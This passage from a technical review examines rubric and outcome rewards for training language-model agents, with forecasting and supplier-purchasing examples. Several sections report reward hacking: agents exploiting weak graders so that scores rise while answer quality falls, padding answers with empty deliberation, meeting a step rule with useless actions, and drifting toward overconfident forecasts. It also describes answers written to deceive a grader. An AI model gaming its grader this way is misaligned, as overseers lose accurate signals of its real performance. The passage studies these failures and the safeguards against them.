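Under a weighted sum, a reminder to drink water can add as much reward as a correct decision about whether to call an ambulance, and it is much easier to produce. If a group of criteria adds reward only when all of them are met, the reminder adds nothing on its own. For example, if a group has three criteria and the model independently meets each of the first two half the time, going from never to always meeting the third raises the expected reward by only a quarter of the group's weight.

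In the last row of the table, each group also has a failure clause, a condition such as delaying urgent care that cancels the group's credit. Removing these clauses lowered appropriateness by 2.3 points. Giving partial credit within groups instead of all-or-nothing credit made almost no difference.

The researchers also put all the criteria into a single group, which amounts to using the minimum score. Appropriateness was just as good, at 36.9, but coverage fell to 33.5. In about two thirds of the rollout groups, every rollout received the same reward, so the model learned nothing from them. A few groups of criteria, perhaps one for each element of the decision, seem a better compromise.

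None of these rewards brought appropriateness back to the untrained model's level, partly because the score is still a sum across groups. The weighted sum lowered appropriateness in medicine, science and dialogue but raised it in creative writing, which the researchers could not fully explain. A language model assigned both scores, so the results do not show how clinicians would rate the answers.

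### A gate with program checks

In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a gate to train a model that answers questions about images. Each rubric labels its criteria as essential or additional. The reward is zero if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more essential criteria score at least 0.5 but less than 1. Otherwise, the reward is the weighted sum of the criterion scores.

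The Huawei researchers spread out closely bunched scores before applying the gate. If four rollouts score 0.92, 0.94, 0.96 and 0.98 on a criterion, the scores become 0.50, 0.67, 0.83 and 1. If every rollout fails the criterion, the scores stay between 0 and 0.5, so a uniformly bad group cannot earn full marks. This works well if a program produced the scores, but it could magnify random error in scores from a language-model grader.

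It also makes the gate depend on the other rollouts. An answer that scored 0.96 on two essential criteria would get no reward if another answer scored 0.98 on both. For a fixed limit such as the approved supplier list, the developer should apply the gate to the original scores.

A program checks the criteria where possible. A language model extracts a value from the answer, such as a time or a number, and the program compares it with the correct value. The model does not receive the correct value, because it might copy that instead of extracting the one in the answer. For the purchasing agent, the model could extract the stated chance that A will be late, and the program could compare it with the delivery record.

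The model averaged 73.5 across 15 benchmarks before training. Training on final answers alone raised the average to between 76.4 and 77.4, depending on the training data, and the full rubric method raised it to between 77.7 and 78.2. The two methods differed in several ways, so the comparison does not show how much the gate contributed.

Yu and colleagues' tests of the grader are more informative about cheating. They wrote 250 answers designed to deceive it. The grader wrongly gave credit on 18.0% of the criteria in these answers. That rate was 22.4% when it could see the correct values and 21.2% when it worked without the checking program. Every version of the grader was about 95% accurate on ordinary answers, so a developer who measured only that accuracy would have missed the difference.

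### One score or one for each step

A single score for the whole rollout gives the same advantage to everything in it. If the best of the four rollouts called A but also asked the production manager whether an idle line costs 60,000 or 70,000, training would encourage both. Over many rollouts, training should stop encouraging the useless question because it also appears in bad ones, but that can take a long time.

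Chen and colleagues call rubrics for intermediate steps process-level rubrics, and note that they can catch an agent that reaches the right answer by faulty reasoning. The model that Fan and colleagues used to judge each step's progress was Jev 1.13, a general decision model that answers yes-or-no questions with probabilities, so they needed no detailed rubric. A step's credit is

c = (p − μ) / max(σ, 0.1),

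where p is the model's probability that the step made progress, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation over the steps of all the rollouts of that task. They multiplied the credit by a weight and added it to the rollout's advantage.

Suppose μ is 0.4 and σ is 0.2, and the decision model scores the call to A at 0.8 and the useless question at 0.1. Their credits are then +2 and −1.5. With a weight of 0.3, the rollout's advantage of +1.34 becomes +1.94 for the call and +0.89 for the question, so training still encourages the question. With a weight of 1, the advantages are +3.34 for the call and −0.16 for the question, so training slightly discourages the question. Fan and colleagues used a weight of 1 for simulated household tasks and 0.3 for simulated shopping.

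Adding step credit to GRPO raised the success rate from 63.7% to 92.9% on household tasks in unfamiliar rooms, and from 59.1% to 72.2% on shopping tasks. At the start of training, all eight rollouts failed in 9 of the 16 household tasks, so the outcomes gave no information about how to do them. The step scores could still distinguish opening the fridge from repeating a useless action. Scoring took less than 2% of the training time and cost under $20 per run. The agent had only 1.5 billion parameters, and larger models may gain less.

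Another experiment replaced the decision model with a simple rule. A step got full marks if it was valid, had an effect and did not repeat an earlier step with the same result. The agent soon learned to look around and check what it was carrying, which met the rule without helping with the task. Partway through training, it succeeded on 11% of tasks in familiar rooms, compared with 37% for ordinary GRPO and 72% with the decision model. Each method was run only once.

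For purchasing, the main difficulty is that these scores were not outcome-blind. Fan and colleagues found that steps with no effect got the same scores in successful and failed episodes, which is reassuring, but luck plays little part in finding a cup and heating it. In a purchase, a late delivery could lower the score of every sensible step before it. In an outcome-blind version, the grader would see the log only up to each step and judge whether that step was worth taking given what the agent knew. Nobody appears to have tested this for decisions under uncertainty.

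### When scores rise and quality does not

An agent in training can learn to exploit its grader's faults. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how much this happens in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Several of them had worked with Gunjal on the original method, and they tested the grader it used, GPT-4o-mini, alongside a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 training steps, they asked three frontier models to check the criteria that the grader had newly marked as met.

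With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, all three models rejected 39% of the new credits in medicine at the first check and 65% by the end. In science, the share rose from 63% to 75%. With the stronger grader, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. On HealthBench, the model trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while its training reward kept rising.

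Both graders made the same kinds of error. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the grader accepted an answer that met only some of them. In 35%, the grader gave credit for something the answer only implied or left out, and in 29% it accepted something that was on topic but was not what the criterion required. When several criteria must all be met, combining them into one long criterion risks the first error. A developer could instead have the grader mark each part separately and have a program give credit only if every part passes.

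A better grader did not solve the whole problem. Even after training with GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, the three frontier models preferred the trained medical model on 85.8% of questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained one on 78.4% when they didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for things an answer should contain, and only about 9% was for whether its content was true or whether it avoided something.

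Mahmoud and colleagues think the main problem is what the rubrics leave out, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes more of the problem to adding up the scores. The second explanation has stronger support in medicine, where regrouping the criteria without changing them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. But most of the loss remained, so a developer should also look for missing criteria.

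Empty deliberation, such as claiming to have considered alternatives, is a form of the same problem, and the medical experiments show how much it can raise the reward. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* edited answers to 300 cases before any training. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the weighted-sum reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. When the same criteria were grouped, naming an item no longer raised the reward.

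A developer can try similar edits on old purchasing records. If adding a sentence about a third supplier raises the reward when the log contains no enquiry, the developer should fix the criterion before training.

### Safeguards during training

Rising rewards cannot show whether training is going well, so the developer needs a second measure. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) has a stronger grader from a different model family mark the agent's work every 20 steps, on tasks unlike those in training. It tracks the gap between the two graders' scores and the share of criteria that only the training grader marks as met. A second grader with the same rubric can reveal marking errors but may miss faults in the rubric itself. Some checks should therefore use a judge that does not see the rubric or, for simulated purchases, the computed expected loss.

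Their remedy is to leave out a random selection of criteria at each step, so that the rubric varies during training. This should make it harder for the agent to gain reward from one criterion that is marked inaccurately, but it doesn't add criteria that are missing from the rubric. *RubricArmor* repairs faults in the rubric before training and presents this as a complement to safeguards used during training.

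The developer should also watch each element's score separately. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, found that scores on some parts of a rubric fall steadily while the total rises, because the model favours the parts with the most criteria. They compared answers separately on each part, which made improvement more stable in chat, science and medicine. In purchasing, this would keep ten criteria about information from outweighing one about values. But it could exaggerate trivial differences on an element where all the rollouts score nearly the same, so it would need a minimum standard deviation like the one in Fan and colleagues' formula.

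A common safeguard is to penalise the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. Bansal and colleagues used such a penalty to keep their rewriter from producing odd text that the grader scored highly. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the penalty restored appropriateness only when it was strong enough to stop the model from learning much.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper way to decide when to stop training. At intervals, they had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how likely it was to write the same answers without it. As the model learns what the rubric requires, the probabilities with and without the rubric converge. With the weak grader, they stopped converging partway through training, within 100 steps of the point where the three frontier models' scores peaked. With the stronger grader, they kept converging to the end, even though judges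 without the rubric preferred the untrained model. A developer can therefore use the method to detect when the agent has stopped learning the rubric, but not when the agent is learning the wrong thing from it.

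## A forecasting agent trained on process scores alone

Chai and colleagues trained their forecasting agent, DeepForecaster, on real events, whose outcomes depend heavily on luck, and gave neither the agent nor its grader those outcomes. Their experiment appears to be the fullest test so far of an outcome-blind rubric as a training reward.

They first checked whether bad reasoning shows up in the results. They looked by hand for reasoning errors in 150 attempts by leading agents at 30 live questions on Polymarket, a website where people bet on events. The errors included overstating evidence and changing a probability without support. The attempts with errors predicted the right outcome about as often as those without.

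The evidence is too weak to support Chai and colleagues' conclusion that outcomes cannot reveal errors in the process. If half the attempts contained errors, a gap in accuracy of up to about 15 percentage points between attempts with and without errors could be due to chance, and an even larger gap could be if several attempts shared each question, as they did here. Accuracy also doesn't detect overconfidence, since an agent that says 95% when its evidence supports 60% is right as often as one that says 60%. One could even argue that the errors did no harm, which would leave little reason to train against them. A better test is whether training against such errors improves the forecasts.

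The *WorldReasoner* benchmark (2026) also scores an agent's forecast, sources and reasoning separately. But it checks the sources against evidence assembled with hindsight, so an agent loses credit for following a sensible lead that came to nothing. That may be acceptable in a test, but it would make a training reward depend partly on luck again.

### Notes that divide the work

A forecasting agent may read dozens of web pages before it answers, which fills its context with old search results. Chai and colleagues gave their agent a tool for writing structured notes. The notes hold its current probabilities and the reasons for them, the evidence it has found, a history of its searches, and a list of things still to check. Each time the agent uses the tool, it replaces the probabilities and the list but adds to the evidence and the history. The software then deletes the raw search results,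 and the agent continues with only the question and its notes.

Each segment ends with a set of notes, and the grader scores each segment separately. The grader sees the agent's searches and reasoning within the segment and the notes the agent started from. A useful search in one segment can therefore earn a high reward even if the agent reasons badly in the next.

The grader cannot check old notes against pages that the software has deleted, and it is instructed to accept inherited notes as valid input. If the grader misses an invented figure once, later segments can rely on that figure without penalty. The developer of a purchasing agent would avoid this problem by keeping the full log for a program to search, even after the agent can no longer see it.

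### The rubric and one scored segment

The rubric has five dimensions with three criteria each. The last column shows the element of decision quality that each dimension mainly covers.

| Dimension | What the grader checks | Element |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Searches could change the forecast, cover the main open questions, and stop when results repeat | Information |
| Evidence | Claims have reliable sources, the sources concern the right event and period, and rumours or repeated reports do not count as independent support | Information |
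| Inference | The agent separates facts from assumptions, considers the main competing scenario, and explains how present evidence could lead to the outcome | Reasoning |
| Probability | The probabilities follow the balance of evidence, have a basis such as past frequencies or a market price, and change in proportion to new evidence | Reasoning |
| History | The notes match what the agent found, keep conflicting evidence, and give the next segment what it needs | Information |

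The grader scores each criterion 0, 1 or 2 and must cite evidence for the score. Its instructions forbid it to make its own forecast, which should make it less likely to reward conclusions it would have reached itself. They also forbid rewarding length or the number of searches, and allow full marks for an unchanged probability when no new information has turned up. Without that last rule, an agent could earn marks by changing its forecast for no reason.

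The reward for a segment is the share of the 30 available marks it earns, or −1 if the grader finds a critical violation. The critical violations are invented or untraceable facts, notes that distort the findings, drifting to a different event or date, leakage of the outcome, and invalid probabilities.

Chai and colleagues print one complete forecast, made on 2 September 2026, of whether Campbell's, the soup company, would report adjusted earnings above $0.39 a share the next day. In the first segment, the agent found that analysts expected $0.39 or $0.40, and that the most recent estimates pointed to about $0.38. Subtracting what the company had already earned from its target for the year left between $0.37 and $0.47 for the quarter. The agent put the chance of earnings above $0.39 at 33%.

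The agent also made a mistake with another estimate of $0.39, which it had found on a general web page. It decided to discard the estimate because the page described a company with fast-growing revenue, while Campbell's revenue was falling. In its notes, however, it cited the figure as a reason to expect a low result, and further down called it unreliable.

The paper does not print the grader's marks, so the following ones are invented. Suppose the segment earns 5 out of 6 on every dimension except evidence, where it earns 4 because of the discarded estimate. The reward is

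(5/6 + 4/6 + 5/6 + 5/6 + 5/6) / 5 = 24/30 = 0.80.

But if the grader decides that the notes distort the findings, the reward is −1. Each mark is worth 1/30, so this verdict lowers the reward by as much as losing 54 marks would, although only 30 are available. The same fault can fall under either rule, because one of the history criteria also requires the notes to match the findings. A developer copying this gate should define "distort" closely and have the grader score some borderline segments several times to see how often its verdict changes.

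The agent's second round of searching moved its forecast to 34%, and the third left it unchanged. By the third round the agent had nothing left on its list to check, so a grader might mark that search down, although it could have turned up a late profit warning.

dpa-AFX's *Campbell's Posts Q4 Loss, Cuts Dividend 36% To Reduce Debt* reports adjusted earnings of $0.39, so the answer was no by one cent. The usual penalty for a probability forecast is the squared gap between the forecast and the result, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. The agent had forecast 0.34, so its penalty was 0.34² ≈ 0.12. With one more cent of earnings, the same work would have received a penalty of 0.66² ≈ 0.44 but the same process score.

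### Training and results

Chai and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model with 35 billion parameters, on 4,730 example segments to teach it to keep notes. Another language model, GLM-5.2, screened the examples for invented facts and similar errors, but nobody selected them for correct forecasts.

During reinforcement learning, the agent made four attempts at each of 680 questions, and GLM-5.2 scored the segments. The questions resolved only after training, so neither the agent nor the grader could have found the answers online.

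One version of the agent was trained with GRPO, which compares attempts at the same question. The other was trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older method that compares the rewards with predictions from a second network trained alongside the agent.

They tested both versions on two sets of live questions. The first came from ForecastBench, a public benchmark, and 229 of its questions had resolved by 16 September. The second was their own set of 126 Polymarket questions about the next day's events. The Brier score is the average squared error of the forecasts, so lower is better, and an agent that always forecast 50% would score 0.25.

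| Version | ForecastBench, Brier | Polymarket, Brier | Polymarket, correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.198 | 0.221 | 69.8% |
| Untrained, with notes | not tested | 0.193 | 71.4% |
| Fine-tuned, with notes | 0.192 | 0.162 | 77.8% |
| The same, then PPO | 0.151 | 0.147 | 77.0% |
| The same, then GRPO | 0.176 | 0.160 | 77.0% |
| PPO only, no notes or fine-tuning | 0.197 | 0.238 | 65.1% |
| GRPO only, no notes or fine-tuning | 0.179 | 0.162 | 73.8% |
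| Market prices | not applicable | 0.134 | 81.8% |

(For the two versions without notes, the Polymarket scores come from adding their published gap to the market's score.)

The PPO version had the best Brier score of any agent on both sets, ahead of much larger models such as GPT-5.5 (0.184 and 0.205) and DeepSeek-V4-Pro (0.199 and 0.153). The comparison somewhat favors the PPO version because the larger models didn't have the notes, which alone improved the untrained model's score by 0.028 on Polymarket. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro also ran at medium reasoning effort.

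Rubric training improved the agent's probabilities more than its predictions. On Polymarket, the agent got 97 questions right after PPO, down from 98, but training still lowered (improved) its Brier score. The trained agent made 26 forecasts with more than 90% confidence, and all 26 were correct. With a sample this small, an agent that was right 95% of the time would get all 26 correct about one time in four. Even so, the untrained model was right on only 77% of the questions where its confidence exceeded 80%, so it had been overconfident.

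On FutureX, a third benchmark, PPO barely changed the score on multiple-choice questions, while GRPO raised the score on the harder ones from 67.9 to 73.5. On the other benchmarks, GRPO had helped much less than PPO. The results differ too much between benchmarks to recommend either method.

### How much the rubric contributed

The rubric reward was added last, after the notes and fine-tuning had already helped. On Polymarket, the Brier score fell by 0.074 from the untrained model to the PPO version. The notes accounted for 0.028 of this, fine-tuning for 0.031, and the rubric reward for 0.015, or about a fifth. On ForecastBench, the rubric reward accounted for 0.041 of a total improvement of 0.047.

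The Polymarket gain could be chance. The results table has no margins of error, but a rough calculation is possible. If the penalties of two versions on the same question typically differ by 0.15, the average difference over 126 questions has a standard error of

0.15/√126 ≈ 0.013,

nearly as large as the gain itself. On 229 questions the standard error would be about 0.010, so the ForecastBench gain looks real. Related questions would make both margins wider, and all the Polymarket questions came from a single week.

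The PPO version without notes was trained on the same rubric, but with one reward for the whole attempt, and it did worse on Polymarket than the untrained model. Chai and colleagues take this as evidence that grading by segment matters. They may well be right, and they prove that segment scores make training less noisy if each score equals the change in expected final reward, though nobody has shown that the rubric's scores do. But this version also lacked the notes and the fine-tuning, and GRPO improved the model without notes, fine-tuning or segments. Isolating the effect of segments would require training a fine-tuned agent with notes on a single reward at the end, and that experiment is missing.

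A more important omission is a comparison model trained on outcomes, using the same starting model, notes and questions but with the squared penalty as the reward instead of the rubric. Other groups have trained forecasters on outcomes, but with different models and questions. The results therefore show that process scores can improve forecasts, but not whether they work better than outcome rewards. Some of the training questions were written to resolve within three to seven days, so at least part of this experiment would have required only a short wait.

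### Market prices and an unchecked grader

The agents could read betting odds, and the grader's instructions allow them to base a probability on market prices. The market outscored every agent, so an agent could improve its Brier score just by learning to look up the price and stay close to it.

In one published example, the question was whether a character would say "leprechaun" in a television episode. The GRPO version began at 4% because the word is uncommon. It then learned that a central character was half leprechaun and found a high price for yes. It explicitly used the price and finished at 95%. Finding the information about the character was good research, but nobody can tell from the result how much the price contributed. Counting how often each version looked up prices before and after training would help.

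Whether looking up market prices counts as cheating depends on the purpose of the test. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) scores forecasts against the market price, so a price in the model's input is leakage. The paper reports an exact or close price in 8 of its 1,024 news summaries. Chai and colleagues score forecasts against the events themselves, so checking the market price is a sensible way to forecast. Their result is hard to carry over to other work, however. A purchasing agent would gain nothing from a habit of looking up market prices, because there is no betting market on whether supplier A will deliver by Friday.

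Chai and colleagues also do not report comparing GLM-5.2's marks with human ones. They could have run the grader on the 150 attempts they had examined by hand and counted how many of the errors it found and how many sound attempts it marked down. The same model also screened the fine-tuning examples, so any kind of error it tends to miss could have passed both the screening and the grading.

The agent's live forecasts improved, which would be unlikely if it had learned only how to get high scores from its grader, GLM-5.2. The PPO version also beat GLM-5.2's forecasts on Polymarket, 0.147 to 0.174 (lower is better), so it was probably doing more than copying them. But fine-tuning alone had already reached 0.162.

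The agent may also have learned less useful habits. Its average output grew from 41,400 tokens (pieces of words) to 47,100 with PPO and 51,500 with GRPO, mostly in the reasoning that the grader reads. Some of the added text may be useful reasoning, but some may be there only because it earns marks. Continuing to research a question did not always improve the forecast either. On ForecastBench, the GRPO version's average confidence rose from 69.8% in its first notes to 74.9% in its last, while its Brier score worsened slightly, from 0.176 to 0.183.

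Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) warn in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that such tests are hard to trust because information about the outcome can leak in many ways, and that good results may not carry over to real forecasting. Using live questions prevents most of the leakage. Chai and colleagues also dropped three agents from the ForecastBench comparison for missing the deadline. The results may still not carry over, because the Polymarket questions concern heavily traded events one day ahead, and only questions that resolved quickly could count toward the ForecastBench score. A firm choosing a supplier for the next five years would need a quite different kind of forecast.

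### Forecasting without choosing

The rubric covers information and reasoning thoroughly. It addresses the frame more briefly, through the violation for drifting to another event or date and the criterion on whether evidence concerns the right period. In one case, the PPO version first gave a 98% chance that Airbnb's share price would reach $188, based on a recent high above that price. It then corrected for the fact that only prices after the market's creation counted and ended at 45%, and the question resolved to no.

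The rubric has no criteria for alternatives, because the question supplies the possible answers and the agent takes no action on them. The competing scenarios in the inference criteria are possible events rather than actions to choose between, such as a buyer would have. The rubric also has no criteria for values, because every forecaster faces the same squared penalty and no principal specifies which errors would be worse.

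In the supplier problem, that difference changes which forecast is better. Suppose supplier A's true chance of being late is 20%, and the agent can only order from A or B. If the agent forecasts 15%, its expected squared penalty is 0.1625, close to the 0.16 it would get by forecasting 20%. But at 15% A looks cheaper, so the agent orders from A and loses 2,000 on average. If it forecasts 40%, its expected penalty rises to 0.20, but it orders from B and loses nothing. Rewarding accurate forecasts would therefore favour the 15% forecast, even though it leads to the worse purchase.

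## Combining resolved outcomes with process scores

A firm eventually learns what each purchase cost, but a developer who trains only on process scores, as Chai and colleagues did, doesn't use that information. Real costs can show that a well-argued habit loses money, which a grader reading the record might miss. But each cost depends partly on luck and is known only after the decision, sometimes long after.

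### Noise and bias

The cost of an order is an unbiased measure of the choice behind it. Over many orders, A's average cost approaches 52,000, regardless of what anyone believes about A. A process score is available before the delivery and excludes luck, but it includes the grader's errors. If the grader makes the same error every time, more rollouts will not average it out.

Suppose the developer has converted the grader's marks into money, and the grader's estimate of A's cost is always wrong by 3,000. The average of n real orders has a standard error of 24,000/√n, so the grader is as accurate as

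(24,000/3,000)² = 64

observed orders. At one order a week, the real costs would take more than a year to catch up.

The grader can still pick the wrong supplier, because B is better by only 2,000. If the grader underestimates A's cost by 3,000, putting it at 49,000, it will rank A above B in every rollout, however long training lasts. Overestimating A's cost by the same amount does no harm here, because the grader will still rank B first. An average of 64 real orders would favour A about 24% of the time, and less often with more orders.

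A weighted average of the two estimates can be more accurate than either. If s is the standard error of the observed average and b is the grader's error, the weight on the grader that gives the lowest mean squared error is

w = s²/(s² + b²).

| Orders observed | Standard error | Weight on grader | Typical error of the mix | Bias left in the mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 6,000 | 80% | 2,683 | 2,400 |
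| 64 | 3,000 | 50% | 2,121 | 1,500 |
| 576 | 1,000 | 10% | 949 | 300 |

The weight should shift towards real costs as more of them come in. But the most accurate mix can still produce the wrong ranking. With 16 orders, its remaining bias of 2,400 is enough to put A ahead on average. To get the ranking right in the long run, a developer would have to give the grader less than two thirds of the weight.

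Nobody knows b exactly, and a developer who knew its direction would subtract it. Developers can roughly estimate the size of b by testing the grader on solved problems.

### Late and missing outcomes

Developers can shorten the wait by choosing decisions that resolve quickly. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that collects about 2,000 questions a day from 72 websites and keeps 500. At 20:00 the agent researches questions due to resolve the next day, and the system stores its work. At 20:30 the next evening the system looks up the answers, computes the rewards and updates the model. Three open models became more accurate and better calibrated over successive rounds.

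Echo, a forecasting system from UniPat AI, also learns from live questions, but Han and colleagues say its rewards come from rubrics. They object that this leaves a gap between the training signal and the real aim of predicting well. Their own results show that outcomes can train a forecaster, but not that they train one better than a rubric does.

The daily schedule would cause a problem for purchases. Han and colleagues' system leaves a question out of the scoring if no answer is available at the appointed time. If a firm checked its deliveries on Friday evening and dropped the orders with no delivery recorded, it would drop the late ones. A would then appear to cost 40,000, and the outcome signal would become biased. The firm should keep every order in the data and score it only when its full cost is known.

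Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, guarded against a similar problem in their test questions. A question about whether something will happen before a deadline can resolve yes at any time but no only at the deadline, so a sample of resolved questions contains too many that resolved yes. Turtel and colleagues therefore kept only questions originally due to close by the time they built the test.

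Outcomes can also expose weaknesses that a process score misses. In *WorldReasoner*, letting models search news from before the forecast date raised their accuracy from 58.7% to 68.8%. When the models also had to build a graph of causes, accuracy was 64.4%, although they identified more of the important events than models that built a graph without searching. Correct forecasts from this version cited more relevant sources and identified more of the important events than incorrect ones, but the benchmark's use of hindsight may explain part of that link. The models often found good evidence and still gave a poor probability, so a developer who rewarded only the evidence would have missed the main fault.

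### The ideal process score

Chai and colleagues derive the process score that could replace the final outcome without changing what the agent learns on average. Let R be the final reward and Vₖ its expected value given everything that happened before segment k. The ideal score for the segment is the change in that expectation:

rₖ* = Vₖ₊₁ − Vₖ.

An agent orders from supplier A half the time and supplier B half the time, and its reward is minus the cost. Before it chooses, its expected reward is −51,000. Ordering from A lowers this to −52,000, so the ideal score is −1,000. Ordering from B raises it to −50,000, so the ideal score is +1,000.

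The real cost gives the same answer on average. Compared with the starting expectation of −51,000, an order from A is 11,000 better if it arrives on time and 49,000 worse if it is late, and

0.8 × 11,000 − 0.2 × 49,000 = −1,000.

The proof for training follows the same lines. Each segment contributes zₖ times its reward to the update, where zₖ is the direction in which the model's weights would have to move to make the segment's actions more likely. With the outcome as the reward, the contribution is zₖ(R − Vₖ). At the end of the segment, zₖ and Vₖ are already fixed, and the average of R over everything that could still happen is Vₖ₊₁ by definition. The average contribution is therefore zₖ(Vₖ₊₁ − Vₖ), which is what the ideal score gives directly. Only the variance differs:

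Var(ideal) = Var(outcome) − E[‖zₖ‖² Var(R | history to the end of segment k)].

The last term is the noise from later events, such as whether the lorry arrives.

In the supplier problem, the agent's preference for A can be represented by one number, the log odds of ordering from A. Then z is 0.5 when the agent orders from A and −0.5 when it orders from B. With the ideal score, every rollout contributes −500, which pushes the agent towards B. With real costs, a rollout contributes +5,500 if the agent chose A and A is on time, −24,500 if it chose A and A is late, and −500 if it chose B. These contributions also average −500, but their standard deviation is about 8,500.

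The ideal score can still include some luck. If a segment contains the call to A, the expected reward at the end of the segment depends on the answer, so bad news lowers the score even though the call was worth making. By the same argument, a grader that scores the call on what it could have revealed removes this noise without changing the average.

No real rubric gives exactly these scores. Chai and colleagues' own rubric allows full marks for a search that rightly leaves the forecast alone, although such a search barely changes the expected final reward. They therefore add a bound for imperfect scores. If r̂ₖ is the rubric's score and

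E[‖zₖ‖²(r̂ₖ − rₖ*)²] ≤ bₖ²,

then the rubric gives a more accurate update than the outcome, in mean squared error, whenever

bₖ < √Var(outcome) − √Var(ideal).

The grader that puts A's cost 3,000 too low passes this test easily, since its error gives a b of about 1,060 and the limit is about 8,500. Yet it scores an order from A at +2,000 instead of −1,000, so the average contribution becomes +250 and the agent learns to buy from A. The bound applies to the contribution from a single rollout. A larger batch reduces the noise in the outcomes but not the grader's error, so beyond about 128 rollouts the real costs give the more accurate update. The result also treats each segment separately, whereas the comparison for a whole attempt depends on how the contributions from different segments vary together.

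### Rewarding honest probabilities

If the agent also reports a probability p, the developer can score it once the result y is known. The Brier reward is minus the squared error,

R = −(p − y)².

Suppose the true chance is 0.7. Reporting 0.7 earns

−(0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7²) = −0.21

on average, and reporting 1.0 earns −0.30. In general, if the true chance is q, the average reward changes with p at the rate 2(q − p), so it is highest at p = q. That makes the Brier reward a proper scoring rule.

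On any one question, however, 1.0 beats 0.7 whenever the event happens, which is 70% of the time. This matters because of the way GRPO turns rewards into updates. Suppose one rollout reports 0.7 and another reports 1.0. If the event happens, their rewards are −0.09 and 0, and subtracting the mean gives the bolder forecast an advantage of +0.045. If the event doesn't happen, the rewards are −0.49 and −1, and the advantage is −0.255. The average is

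0.7 × 0.045 − 0.3 × 0.255 = −0.045,

so training correctly discourages the bolder forecast. But GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which turns the two advantages into +1 and −1. The average is then 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, and training encourages certainty. Even with a minimum standard deviation of 0.1, the average would still be slightly positive, at +0.015.

Turtel and colleagues saw this in 2025. After ordinary GRPO, 39.3% of their model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. Without the division, the share was 7.9%.

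A rubric can also distort the incentive to report honest probabilities. Suppose the developer adds 0.2 times a score that rises with the agent's confidence, perhaps because the grader likes decisive reports. If the agent believes the probability is q, and q is above one half, its best report moves from q to q + 0.1. An agent that believes 0.7 would then report 0.8, losing 0.01 on the Brier reward and gaining 0.02 from the rubric. In the supplier problem, an agent that believes A has an 80% chance of being on time would write 90%. If it then used the figure on its form to decide, A would seem to cost 46,000 and the agent would choose the wrong supplier.

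Even a sensible criterion can have this effect. If the grader deducts λ(p − m)² for straying from a past frequency m, the best report is

(q + λm)/(1 + λ).

With q = 0.7, m = 0.4 and λ = 0.5, the best p to report is 0.6, even if the agent has good evidence that this case is unusual. The developer can avoid this problem by using the rubric to score only the research and sources and leaving the probability to the scoring rule, because a rubric score that doesn't depend on p can't change which p is best.

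### Forecasters trained on outcomes

Turtel and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model with the Brier reward, using about 10,000 Polymarket questions and recent news headlines. The model saw each question only once, in date order, because it learned the answers when questions were repeated. With 100,000 more generated questions, and seven forecasts combined for each test question, the Brier score improved from 0.215 to 0.190. OpenAI's o1, a leading model at the time, scored 0.202, and the market scored 0.151. The model did not search for evidence itself, so it learned from the outcomes how to interpret evidence but not how to find it.

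Rewarding outcomes alone did not keep the text readable. Some answers switched between English and Chinese or broke into fragments, and the reward did not penalize this if the final number was good. The researchers therefore added a small process score to the outcome reward, with penalties for gibberish, unexplained foreign text and missing explanations, and a possible bonus for explanation quality.

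The Brier reward is one of many proper scoring rules. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained the same 120-billion-parameter model with five of them on 7,076 questions and tested it on 965 others. They did not divide by the standard deviation. They also left out the usual penalty for moving away from the original model, because it would make the agent trade off accuracy against staying close to that model. The log rule's reward is the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, so it penalizes confident mistakes severely. Of the two beta rules, Beta(8,8) concentrates on errors near 50% and Beta(2,8) on errors at low probabilities. Calibration error is the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened.

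| Training reward | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.186 | 0.110 |
| Log | 0.165 | 0.043 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.045 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 |

All five rules helped, and the choice between the log and Brier rules made little difference to accuracy. The Brier-trained model had a very slightly better Brier score in the main test, but when the researchers trained each version three times, the log version was slightly ahead, 0.1651 to 0.1662. The log version's forecasts also varied less at random, while the Brier version drew more information from the evidence. The log rule may therefore suit a firm that acts on one forecast at a time, and the Brier rule may suit one that averages many forecasts.

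None of these rules is designed for a particular purchase. If the true chance that A is late is 20%, even Beta(2,8) gives a better average score to a forecast of 15%, which leads to the wrong supplier, than to one of 40%. The developer could instead penalize the agent 50,000 if its forecast points to A and A is late, or 10,000 if it points to B and A is on time. A forecast of 15% would then lose 0.2 × 50,000 = 10,000 on average, and a forecast of 40% would lose 0.8 × 10,000 = 8,000.

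These losses also form a proper scoring rule, with all its weight at a probability of one in six. The 40% forecast scores better by 2,000, the difference between the suppliers. The disadvantage is that forecasts of 17% and 90% earn the same reward, so the agent learns little that would help on a purchase with different prices.

### Adding the scores, or using one as a gate

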